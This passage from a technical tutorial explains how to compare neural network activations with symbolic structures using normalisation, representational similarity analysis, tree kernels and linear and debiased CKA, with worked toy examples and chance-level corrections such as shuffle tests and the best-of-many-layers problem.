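| Lists of three to five nouns | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentences | Typically above 50% |

The figure for complex sentences is better than it looks, because a decoder that got each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce a 12-word sentence only 54% of the time. The low figures are still hard to interpret. The vector may lack some of the information, or the decoder may have failed to learn to extract it.

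The decoder's task can also favour one of the rival models. A decoder that outputs words in their original order might rely on positional information even if the vector also contained grammatical structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore also trained decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The section on rebuilding activations reports which role schemes did best.

An analyst who tries five layers and reports the best one should choose the layer on one set of inputs and report its score on another, or luck will inflate the result. The alternative is to analyse every layer and token, as McCoy and colleagues did for the input tokens of GPT-OSS-20b. Their analysis took a little over 3,000 hours of computing time on high-end GPUs. They skipped any text that was the same in every prompt and used only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that each filler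 had one vector of its own.

### Rogue dimensions and normalisation

One coordinate with large numbers can dominate cosines, just as the 100 for capital letters dominated distances. The cosine of the angle between (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is

100 × 100 / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

so the vectors look almost identical. Without the first coordinate they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found coordinates like this in language models and named them "rogue dimensions". They dominate measures such as cosine similarity but matter little to the model's behaviour.

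Centring subtracts each coordinate's average over all the inputs. This removes a rogue dimension that is always 100, but not one that varies. Suppose the first coordinate is either 110 or 90, and the other two are (1, 0) for lists that start with A and (0, 1) for lists that start with C. The four possible vectors have an average of (100, 0.5, 0.5).

| Cosine between | Raw | Centred | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
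| (110, 1, 0) and (90, 1, 0): same letter | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.33 |
| (110, 1, 0) and (110, 0, 1): different letters | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.33 |

After centring alone, the two vectors for the same letter point in nearly opposite directions, because the first coordinate still varies far more than the others. Z-scoring centres each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation, which here is 10 for the first and 0.5 for the other two. All three then have equal weight, and the vectors for the same letter become the more similar pair.

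Equal weight isn't always right, however, because a coordinate that contains only tiny random fluctuations counts as much as any other. A coordinate that never varies has to be dropped, since its standard deviation is zero. Centring can also mislead. Dujmović and colleagues cite a study by Ramírez in which subtracting the mean changed which conditions looked most alike, and could make clearly different similarity matrices correlate highly. This problem applies to measures based on angles. Centring doesn't change the straight-line distance between two vectors, because it subtracts the same mean from both.

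McCoy and colleagues z-scored all their language-model vectors. They argue that this does not change what their analysis models can express, because a linear layer can compensate for it. They reversed the z-scoring before feeding rebuilt vectors to GPT-OSS-20b.

Their argument applies to methods that fit a linear map, but not to direct comparisons of distances. In the toy data set, AA is at (4, 0), AC at (6, 2) and CA at (8, 0), so AA is 2.8 from AC and 4 from CA. Z-scoring over the four lists divides the first coordinate by about 2.24 and the second by 1, which changes these distances to 2.2 and 1.8. AA's nearest neighbour changes from AC to CA, although AA is equally far from both in the symbolic code. An analyst who compares distances should therefore choose a normalisation before looking at the scores, and report whether the result holds under a different one.

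## Comparing the two spaces by pairwise similarities

An analyst can compare two spaces without converting one into the other by checking whether inputs that lie close together in the first also lie close together in the second. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman. They argued in 1970 that a person's mental representation of a square must resemble that of a rectangle more than that of a green flash, but need not itself be square. Laakso and Cottrell applied the idea to artificial neural networks in 2000, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced neuroscientists to the version now known as representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008.

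### RSA on the toy data

The analyst chooses a similarity or distance measure for each space, computes it for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two resulting matrices. Both matrices are symmetric and their diagonals contain only comparisons of each input with itself, so the correlation uses just the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal (the "upper triangle"), where *n* is the number of inputs.

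The four toy lists give six pairs. Straight-line (Euclidean) distances are the obvious choice for both spaces:

| Pair | Distance between symbolic codes | Distance between activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| AA and AC | 2 | 2.83 |
| AA and CA | 2 | 4 |
| AA and CC | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| AC and CA | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| AC and CC | 2 | 4 |
| CA and CC | 2 | 2.83 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is only 0.44, even though the activations are an exact linear image of the symbolic code. The symbolic model puts AA and CC at the same distance as AC and CA, because the two lists in each pair differ in every position. The matrix W doubles the first number of the code and adds the second number to it, which puts AA and CC 6.32 apart but AC and CA 2.83 apart.

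The symbolic column has only two values, 2 for lists that share a filler-role pair and 2.83 for lists that share none. Replacing them with any other two numbers leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged, as long as the larger number still marks the less similar lists. Counting the positions in which two lists differ (1 or 2) therefore also gives 0.44, without assigning numbers to the letters.

Other choices matter more. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, measured similarity within each space by the cosine and then used Pearson's correlation across spaces. Others correlate ranks instead (Spearman's correlation). Here are the scores that five reasonable recipes give for the same four lists, with the same treatment applied to both spaces:

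| Distance | Correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Spearman | 0.22 |
| Euclidean | Pearson | 0.44 |
| Cosine | Pearson | 0.57 |
| Euclidean after z-scoring | Pearson | 0.70 |
| Cosine after centring | Pearson | 0.79 |

The plain cosine is a bad choice for this symbolic code. It gives AA and CC a similarity of 1, because (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, although the two lists share no letters. Centring removes this problem.

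### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Let X be the matrix of symbolic codes and Y the matrix of activation vectors, with one row per input and with the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

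CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For the toy data, centring gives these rows:

| List | Row of X | Row of Y |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| AC | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| CA | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| CC | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The three products are then small matrices:

- YᵀX has rows (8, 4) and (0, 4), so its squared norm is 64 + 16 + 0 + 16 = 96.
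- XᵀX has rows (4, 0) and (0, 4), so its norm is √32.
- YᵀY has rows (20, 4) and (4, 4), so its norm is √448.

CKA is therefore 96 / √(32 × 448) ≈ 0.80.

The formula multiplies columns by columns, but it can also be written in terms of pairs of inputs, which RSA compares too. Kornblith and colleagues show that ‖YᵀX‖² equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the matrices of inner products between all pairs of inputs in each space. CKA is thus the cosine between those two matrices, treated as long vectors. Unlike RSA, CKA includes the diagonal and doesn't subtract the average over pairs. It also can't be negative, since its numerator is a sum of squares. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites work showing that linear CKA is equivalent, under certain conditions, to RSA with "whitened" dissimilarity matrices. In general, though, 0.80 on one scale doesn't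 necessarily indicate a better match than 0.44 on the other. CKA also tends to be high when there are few inputs and the vectors are long, as the next section explains.

The measures differ in which changes to the activations leave the score alone:

| Change to the activation vectors | RSA, Euclidean and Pearson | RSA, cosine and Pearson | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate them all | Same score | Same score | Same score |
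| Double every number | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Add the same vector to each | Same score | Different score | Same score |
| Multiply each vector by its own positive number | Different score | Same score | Different score |
| Stretch one coordinate | Different score | Different score | Different score |

The problem with W appears in the last row, where it stretches the space. McCoy and colleagues would not count a stretch as a difference, because the next layer can compensate for it. Kornblith and colleagues know this argument but still want a measure that is sensitive to stretching. They observe that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions in which the activation vectors vary most), so training reproduces the relative scale of directions. Scale also affects learning, because gradient descent, the standard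 training procedure, makes faster progress along directions with more variance. A measure that ignored scale would give two networks that matched only in their largest directions the same score as two that matched only in their smallest.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions. A score of 0.44 is good evidence that the toy network does not reproduce the symbolic model's distances, but it does not count against the linear code, which a fitted map recovers exactly.

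### Symbolic structures that have no vectors

RSA needs only a number for each pair of inputs, so the analyst can write down the dissimilarities that a theory implies without constructing a vector code. For instance, *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) used sequences built on eight abstract patterns. Its reference matrix has a 0 for two sequences with the same pattern and a 1 for two with different patterns. *Context Is King* (2026) tested whether a prompt can make a language model arrange items in a ring. Its reference distance between items *i* and *j* out of *N* is the smaller of |*i* − *j*| and *N* − |*i* − *j*|, so in a ring of seven the first and last items are 1 apart. The model's vectors had to be centred first, because a large component common to all of them hid the ordering. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in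 language model training* (2025) turned linguistic categories into such matrices and tracked the match through training.

Two sentences can be partly alike in structure, so the similarity between their parse trees should be graded rather than just 0 or 1. A tree kernel measures this similarity by counting the fragments that the two trees share. In the version by Collins and Duffy, a fragment is a connected piece of a tree that never splits a grammar rule, so it includes either all of a node's children or none of them.

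The phrase "the apple" is a noun phrase (NP) made of a determiner (D) and a noun (N). Its tree uses three rules (NP → D N, D → *the* and N → *apple*) and contains six fragments. Each fragment has weight λⁿ, where n is the number of rules it contains and λ is a parameter between 0 and 1, so larger fragments count less.

| Fragment of "the apple" | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.5 | Also in "the pear"? |
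|---|---|---|---|
| D → *the* | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| N → *apple* | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| NP → D N, no words filled in | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| NP with *the* filled in | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| NP with *apple* filled in | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| NP with both words filled in | 1 | 0.125 | No |

At λ = 1 the two phrases share three fragments, and each phrase shares six with itself. Big trees have more fragments to share, so the analyst normalises by dividing the count for a pair by the geometric mean of the two self-counts:

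3 / √(6 × 6) = 0.5

At λ = 0.5 the shared weight is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 and each self-count is 2.125, so the normalised kernel is 1.25 / 2.125 ≈ 0.59. The phrases are more similar at this lower λ because it gives more relative weight to small fragments, most of which they share. Listing every fragment would take far too long for large trees, but a recursive formula gives the total using pairs of nodes, one from each tree.

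CKA can use the same kernel, because its general definition accepts any valid kernel in place of XXᵀ and centres the rows and columns of the resulting kernel matrix.

### Arithmetic expressions with known trees

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) founded this approach in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*. They wanted to compare activations with whole syntax trees, but training a probe to output a tree would have required a complicated model, perhaps no easier to understand than the network under study.

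They began with an artificial language in which each expression has exactly one correct tree. Its expressions add and subtract digits modulo 10, with brackets around every operation. In ((6+2)−(3+7)), the left bracket equals 8 and the right one equals 0, so the value is 8. They trained three recurrent networks of the same design. Each network represents an expression by the 128 numbers it holds after reading the last symbol. One network had to output the value of the expression, and another the depth of its tree. The third had to rewrite the expression with the operators in front, turning the example into (−(+62)(+37)). This task, called infix-to-prefix, depends most on the tree. A fourth encoder had random weights and was not trained.

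They tested these encoders on 2,000 expressions, which make 1,999,000 pairs. For each pair, they measured the network distance as cosine distance and the symbolic distance as the difference in value, the difference in depth, or 1 minus the normalised tree kernel. They then correlated the network and symbolic distance matrices using Pearson's coefficient. The kernel columns below use λ = 0.5.

| Encoder | RSA with value | RSA with depth | RSA with tree kernel | Regression variant with tree kernel |
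|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained on infix-to-prefix | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The RSA scores are mostly as expected. The network trained on a property scores highest on that property, and only the infix-to-prefix network scores well on the tree kernel. The network trained on value scores 0.01 on the tree kernel, although evaluating a nested expression requires respecting its brackets. But by the end of the expression the network needs only the answer, so its last vector may no longer encode the tree.

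The regression variant in the final column, called RSA-regress, uses 200 additional expressions as reference points. Each test expression has 200 similarities to these reference points in the network and another 200 under the tree kernel. A linear regression predicts the tree-kernel similarities from the network similarities, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on expressions left out of the fit. This is closer to a probe than to RSA, because the regression can use whichever aspects of the network's similarities help and discard the rest. For the network trained on value, the RSA score for depth is 0.05 but the RSA-regress score is 0.55, so information about depth is available even though it barely affects the overall arrangement of expressions.

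### The untrained baseline

Even an untrained network scores clearly above zero, because random weights still turn similar inputs into related activations. An ordinary linear probe recovered tree depth from the untrained encoder with a correlation of 0.80.

The −0.33 is harder to explain. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute it to a difference in levels, since most pairs are very dissimilar according to the tree kernel but similar in the untrained encoder. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pearson's correlation ignores levels. For example, dissimilarities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 correlate perfectly with 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. A negative correlation means that expressions that are more alike according to the kernel tend to have activations that are further apart in the untrained encoder. Some property of the expressions must push the two measures in opposite directions. It could plausibly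 be their size, which affects both the kernel and the untrained activations, but Chrupała and Alishahi do not test this.

Whatever the cause, they argue that 0.53 understates what the infix-to-prefix network learned, because its score before training was −0.33. They prefer to subtract the untrained score from the trained one, which gives 0.53 − (−0.33) = 0.86.

Chrupała and Alishahi warn against the same subtraction for the regression variant, which gives 0.96 − 0.63 = 0.33. An untrained network gets a positive regression score whenever its activations allow any useful prediction, regardless of how they encode the information. Here, the untrained and trained encoders arrange the expressions in nearly opposite ways relative to the kernel, but a regression can use either arrangement, so subtracting one score from the other would cancel out much of what training changed. They recommend reporting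 plain RSA alongside the regression variant. Showing the trained and untrained scores side by side is safer still, since a difference between two correlations is hard to interpret even for plain RSA.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares language models with brain recordings. It regresses each brain matrix on several matrices at once, including one from an untrained GPT and one for stimulus length, so that the trained model's measured contribution is only what these cannot explain. The same design would suit a symbolic model, but the analyst has to think of the controls in advance.

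### Real sentences

Chrupała and Alishahi then applied both methods to 2,002 English sentences with hand-annotated trees. They replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder so that the kernel would measure only structure. "The apple" and "the pear", for example, then get a similarity score of 1. The encoders were BERT, a Transformer Google had released the year before, and InferSent, an older recurrent network. Both are much less capable than current language models, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

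| Encoder (λ = 0.5) | RSA, untrained | RSA, trained | Regression variant, untrained | Regression variant, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

A bag of words scored 0.18 with RSA and 0.50 with the regression variant. It doesn't encode word order and the trees contained no words, so the match must come from properties that vary with both the words and the trees, such as sentence length and the presence of words like *because*. Trained BERT's last layer scored higher than the bag of words with the regression variant (0.59) but not with RSA (0.16). With λ = 1, which gives large fragments full weight, the bag of words fell to −0.01 and trained BERT's best layer to 0.18, while the untrained version scored −0.07. The stricter kernel therefore gives better evidence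 of syntax, even though the scores are lower. BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 of its 24, depending on the measure.

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) built their method around comparing rival hypotheses. They took BERT's vector for the verb in sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and asked whether it reflects the subject, *doctors*, more than the nearer noun, *cars*. Each rival model joined a standard word vector for the verb to one for a noun. The noun was the subject in the first model, the nearer noun in the second, and a noun absent from the sentence in the third, the null model.

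| Sentence type | Subject | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase ("by the cars") | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| With a relative clause ("that … the cars") | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |

The absolute scores mean little, since even a noun that isn't there scores 0.440. All three models include the verb, and *is* and *are* differ enough in BERT to produce most of the match. The models also give the noun exactly half of the vector, which nobody expects BERT to do. Because all three exaggerate the noun's share in the same way, Lepori and McCoy interpret only the differences between the models' scores. In the first row, the subject adds 0.084 to the null score and the other noun adds 0.038.

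Their experiment on pronouns controls better for word position. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", *himself* refers to the second noun, but *him* in its place would refer to the first. In both cases, the model containing the noun that the pronoun refers to scored higher, by 0.717 to 0.696 and by 0.726 to 0.715. These margins are small but were consistent over 100 random samples of 200 sentences, although the samples overlapped because each corpus had fewer than 1,900 sentences, all built from templates.

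*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) similarly uses RSA to choose between hypotheses, here about a symbolic mechanism in Transformers trained on sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. The researchers first intervened on the networks and identified a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as the likely source of an abstract code. They then used RSA to show that the heads' activations reflect a token's role, A or B, and not its identity. Because the interventions came first, RSA was used to interpret components that the researchers already knew to matter for the output.

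### Shuffled labels

Cowley and colleagues show that the correlation expected by chance can be far from zero even without a confound in the usual sense. They asked whether the language model Gemma-2-2b arranges words for states of water the same way it arranges temperatures. They compared "moves", which are differences between two vectors in the same domain. For example, the move from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of 49 water moves and between every pair of the matching temperature moves, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. They chose ranks over CKA because earlier work had found that cosine distances between remote concepts keep their order but not their proportions.

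The correlation was 0.62. When the researchers randomly reassigned the labels in one domain, it still averaged 0.31, because two moves that start or end at the same point resemble each other whatever their labels are. About half of the correlation therefore came from how the researchers built the matrices. The correlation for the real pairing was still well above those for the shuffled pairings, 95% of which fell below 0.41.

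Combinations of symbolic parts create the same dependence when they have parts in common. Shuffling should preserve this dependence and break only the correspondence being tested, as it did here. The shuffle tests whether the correspondence between the domains is better than an arbitrary one. An untrained network is still needed to show how much of that correspondence existed before learning.

### When the right model scores low

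A network can compute two features equally well and still give one of them far more room in its activations. Suppose a network marks an easy feature as +3 or −3 in one coordinate and a hard feature as +1 or −1 in another. The next layer can read both without error from the signs. If all four combinations are equally common and there are many inputs, four kinds of pairs occur equally often:

| The two inputs differ in | Distance in the network | Model with the easy feature only | Model with the hard feature only | Model with both |
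|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The easy feature | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 6.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **RSA score** | | **0.96** | **0.22** | **0.83** |

The model with both features is the correct one, and it loses to a model that leaves out half of what the network computes.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute an easy feature and a hard feature of strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks computed both perfectly on new strings. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in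 the layer before the output, against about 5% for the hard one.

The researchers also checked that the network uses both features. Adding a vector along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature and left the other answer unchanged. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller vector, as expected if that feature occupies less of the space.

RSA gives misleading similarity rankings for such networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed easy ones. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

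The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different intermediate activations, so two networks can agree on every answer and still have different geometries.

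Symbolic structure is the hard feature only in some cases, so the analyst can't simply allow for a known bias. When Lampinen and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, while the identity of the first bracket explained the most in the decoder. With English-like sentences, sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder, and the identities of particular nouns explained the most near the output. The same symbolic model could therefore score high or low in one network depending on where the analyst recorded the activations.

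In principle, a system could carry out a fully systematic symbolic procedure while its activations looked like noise under any ordinary similarity measure. The 2025 paper gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Such calculation is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason learned networks use codes that are easier to read.

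A high score still gives information about the features that dominate the space, which did affect the output in these experiments. A low score does not show whether the structure is absent, stretched or faint, and Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better metric alone can distinguish these cases. An analyst could weight every direction equally, regardless of its variance, but only two directions in their two-feature network affect the output, so the comparison would be mostly noise.

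## How sample size and dimension inflate similarity scores

Two tables of random numbers can get a raw CKA score above 0.9 when there are few inputs and the vectors are long. A score therefore means little without knowing what unrelated data of the same size would get.

### The chance level of CKA

Suppose X has *n* rows and *p* columns, Y has *n* rows and *q* columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, and each part has a predictable size:

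- YᵀX has *pq* entries. Each is a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers, so its square averages *n*, and ‖YᵀX‖² is about *npq*.
- XᵀX has *p* diagonal entries, each close to *n*, and roughly *p*² other entries whose squares average *n*. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about *pn*² + *p*²*n* = *np*(*n* + *p*).
- By the same reasoning, ‖YᵀY‖² is about *nq*(*n* + *q*).

Putting these together gives

CKA ≈ *npq* / √(*np*(*n* + *p*) × *nq*(*n* + *q*)) = √(*pq* / ((*n* + *p*)(*n* + *q*)))

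Statisticians had an almost identical formula by 2008, with *n* + 1 in place of *n*, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

| Inputs | Dimensions of X | Dimensions of Y | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 25,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.04 |

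*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) reports this experiment with 200 inputs and 8,192 random dimensions on each side. The similarity score was 0.976, the value the formula predicts.

Comparing each input with itself inflates the score. High-dimensional random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each has a large inner product only with itself. With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the diagonal of XXᵀ accounts for about 95% of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, so it is high when both matrices are almost entirely diagonal, whatever the inputs were.

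A small symbolic code lowers the chance level but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the chance level differs between role schemes. For random lists of exactly six letters, a bag of words that counts each letter varies in 25 dimensions after centring, while a left-to-right code with a separate entry for every letter in every position varies in 150. With 200 random activation vectors of length 4,096, the formula gives a chance level of 0.33 for the bag of words and 0.64 for the left-to-right code. An analyst who compared these raw scores would conclude that the network represents order, even though its activations were noise.

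### Activations that vary in few directions

Real activations usually have a lower chance level than their length suggests, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure the effective number of directions by the participation ratio:

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

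Here each λ is the variance along one principal component. If *k* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ equals *k*. When the directions have unequal variance, the derivation above gives the same formula, with the two participation ratios in place of *p* and *q*.

For example, suppose ten directions out of 4,096 have variance 400 and the rest have variance 1. Those ten directions hold about half of the total variance, and γ is only about 41. Two unrelated networks of this kind, compared on 200 inputs, would score about 0.17 by chance instead of 0.95.

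Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings with image classifiers and found that recordings in shuffled order did not score the same as random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation at each recording site. Murphy and colleagues suggest that raw CKA responds to some general structure of brain data. A simpler explanation may be that shuffling the images preserves the correlations between recording sites, and so the low participation ratio, while independent random numbers lack these correlations.

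### Searching for the nearest symbol

Dimension has the opposite effect when an analyst interprets an activation vector by finding the most similar vector in a codebook of symbols. Chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√*D*, where *D* is the length of the vectors, so they are larger in short vectors. The search also returns the best of many candidates, and the largest of *N* random cosines is roughly

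√(2 ln *N*) / √*D*

For *N* = 50,000 and *D* = 4,096, this gives 4.65 × 0.016 ≈ 0.07. The best match in a codebook this large will have a cosine of about 0.07 even if the codebook is unrelated to the network.

A codebook ten times larger barely changes this number, but vectors with fewer dimensions raise it a lot. In 64 dimensions, the size of McCoy and colleagues' small encodings, the best of 50,000 random candidates has a cosine of about 0.5. High-dimensional vectors that vary in few directions behave like low-dimensional ones. If 4,096-dimensional vectors spread evenly over 41 directions, the best chance match has a cosine of about 0.6.

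If the analyst knows the right symbol for each input, it is better to report how often the search finds that symbol. With 50,000 candidates, a random guess is right once in 50,000 tries on average, whatever the cosines are.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the standard correction removes it:

1. Compute XXᵀ and set its diagonal to zero. Call the remaining entries *a*ᵢⱼ, the sum of row *i* *s*ᵢ, and the sum of all entries *t*.
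2. Replace each off-diagonal entry with *a*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ/(*n* − 2) − *s*ⱼ/(*n* − 2) + *t*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)). This is centring, adjusted for the missing diagonal.
3. Do the same to YYᵀ and take the cosine between the two adjusted matrices.

For the four toy lists, the adjusted entries are:

| Pair | Symbolic code | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| AA and AC | 0.67 | 4 |
| AA and CA | 0.67 | 0 |
| AA and CC | −1.33 | −4 |
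| AC and CA | −1.33 | −4 |
| AC and CC | 0.67 | 0 |
| CA and CC | 0.67 | 4 |

The products of the two columns add up to 16, and their squares add up to 5.33 and 64, so the debiased score is 16/√(5.33 × 64) ≈ 0.87. The raw score was 0.80, so debiasing can raise a score as well as lower it. It can also produce negative scores, because the estimate for unrelated data varies around zero.

The correction works well on random data. It reduced Tang and colleagues' score from 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula above, raw CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. They found that raw CKA did rise steeply, while the debiased score stayed near zero.

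In brain scans of people looking at 720 images, raw CKA was only slightly higher for correctly ordered data than for shuffled data. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled data and positive for correctly ordered data in several visual areas. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas match the early layers of image classifiers and later areas match later layers.

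However, the usual debiased estimator corrects only for the limited number of inputs. Chun and colleagues show that it scores too low when the analyst records only some of the units. If two systems have participation ratios γ₁ and γ₂, and the analyst records *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ randomly chosen units, the expected score is about the true CKA divided by

√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/*Q*₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/*Q*₂))

In one of their simulations, two systems with a true CKA of 1 each vary equally in 300 directions, and the analyst records 200 units from each. The formula predicts a score of only 0.40. They argue that Murphy and colleagues were wrong to treat the estimator as insensitive to the number of units, since this holds only when the true CKA is zero. Their own estimator also leaves out every term that pairs a unit with itself. A small bias remains because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is biased.

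This second correction is essential for brain recordings, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. Analysts of neural networks also need it if they keep a random 200 units per layer to save memory, but not if they record every unit in the layer and know every column of the symbolic code.

### Shuffling the inputs

The analyst can find the chance level of any measure by shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score, because shuffling breaks the link between the two descriptions of each input but leaves the geometry of each space intact. Over all 24 possible orderings of the toy data, raw CKA averages 0.53, so chance alone would produce most of the original 0.80. Debiased CKA averages zero, but eight of the 24 orderings reach the observed 0.87, giving a *p*-value of 8/24. Four lists are therefore too few to distinguish the match from chance, even though a linear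 map relates the two spaces exactly.

With more inputs, there are too many orderings to try them all. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a random sample of *K* shuffles and compute

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (*K* + 1)

With their 200 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201. They also convert the score *s* into a calibrated score, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and set the result to zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

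The analyst needs to shuffle inputs rather than individual pairs, because one unusual input in a set of 200 affects 199 of the 19,900 pairs. Suppose the activation vectors are all at right angles to one another and differ only in length. The squared distance between two inputs is then the sum of their squared lengths. If the other space has the same form, the RSA score is the correlation between the inputs' squared lengths in the two spaces. For unrelated spaces, the score has a standard deviation of 1/√199 ≈ 0.07. Treating the 19,900 pairs as independent would give 0.007, so an analyst would mistake a score of 0.05, which is well within the range of chance, for overwhelming evidence.

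What counts as an input depends on what the analyst sampled. For instance, Cowley and colleagues compared moves between concepts but shuffled the concepts themselves.

Gröger and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every permitted ordering is equally likely under the hypothesis of no relationship, so grouped inputs need more care. Suppose 200 sentences come from ten templates, 20 from each. Shuffling all 200 mismatches both templates and words, so any symbolic model that separates the templates will beat chance. Shuffling only within templates tests whether the model explains anything beyond the differences between templates.

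Even a tiny *p*-value rules out only the absence of any relationship. Tang and colleagues computed debiased CKA between seven language models from several developers, using 200 questions. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the trained weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46. Debiasing had removed the inflation from small samples, so the remaining similarity must be real, presumably because all the models received the same questions and had similar architectures. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore still necessary after debiasing and shuffling.

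### The best of many layers

Reporting the highest score among several layers inflates the result for the same reason that searching a codebook does. If an analyst tests five layers that are unrelated to the symbolic structure at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant is 23%. With 48 layers, the chance is 91%. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figures are lower, but calculating them requires knowing how similar the layers are.

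Gröger and colleagues avoid the calculation by including the selection of the best score in the shuffle test. They apply the same random reordering to every layer, which preserves the similarity between layers, then recompute all the scores and record the highest. Repeating this gives the distribution of best scores expected by chance, which they compare with the real best score. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest raw CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating each score separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

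An analyst who tries five role schemes on 48 layers makes 240 comparisons, and every shuffle has to repeat all 240. The resulting *p*-value shows whether the best combination beats chance, but not whether the winning layer or scheme is better than the runner-up. Testing that requires comparing the two directly on new inputs.

### What calibration did to a claim about convergence

These corrections can change a study's conclusion. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Larger networks also have longer vectors and more layers, and both raise the similarity scores expected by chance.

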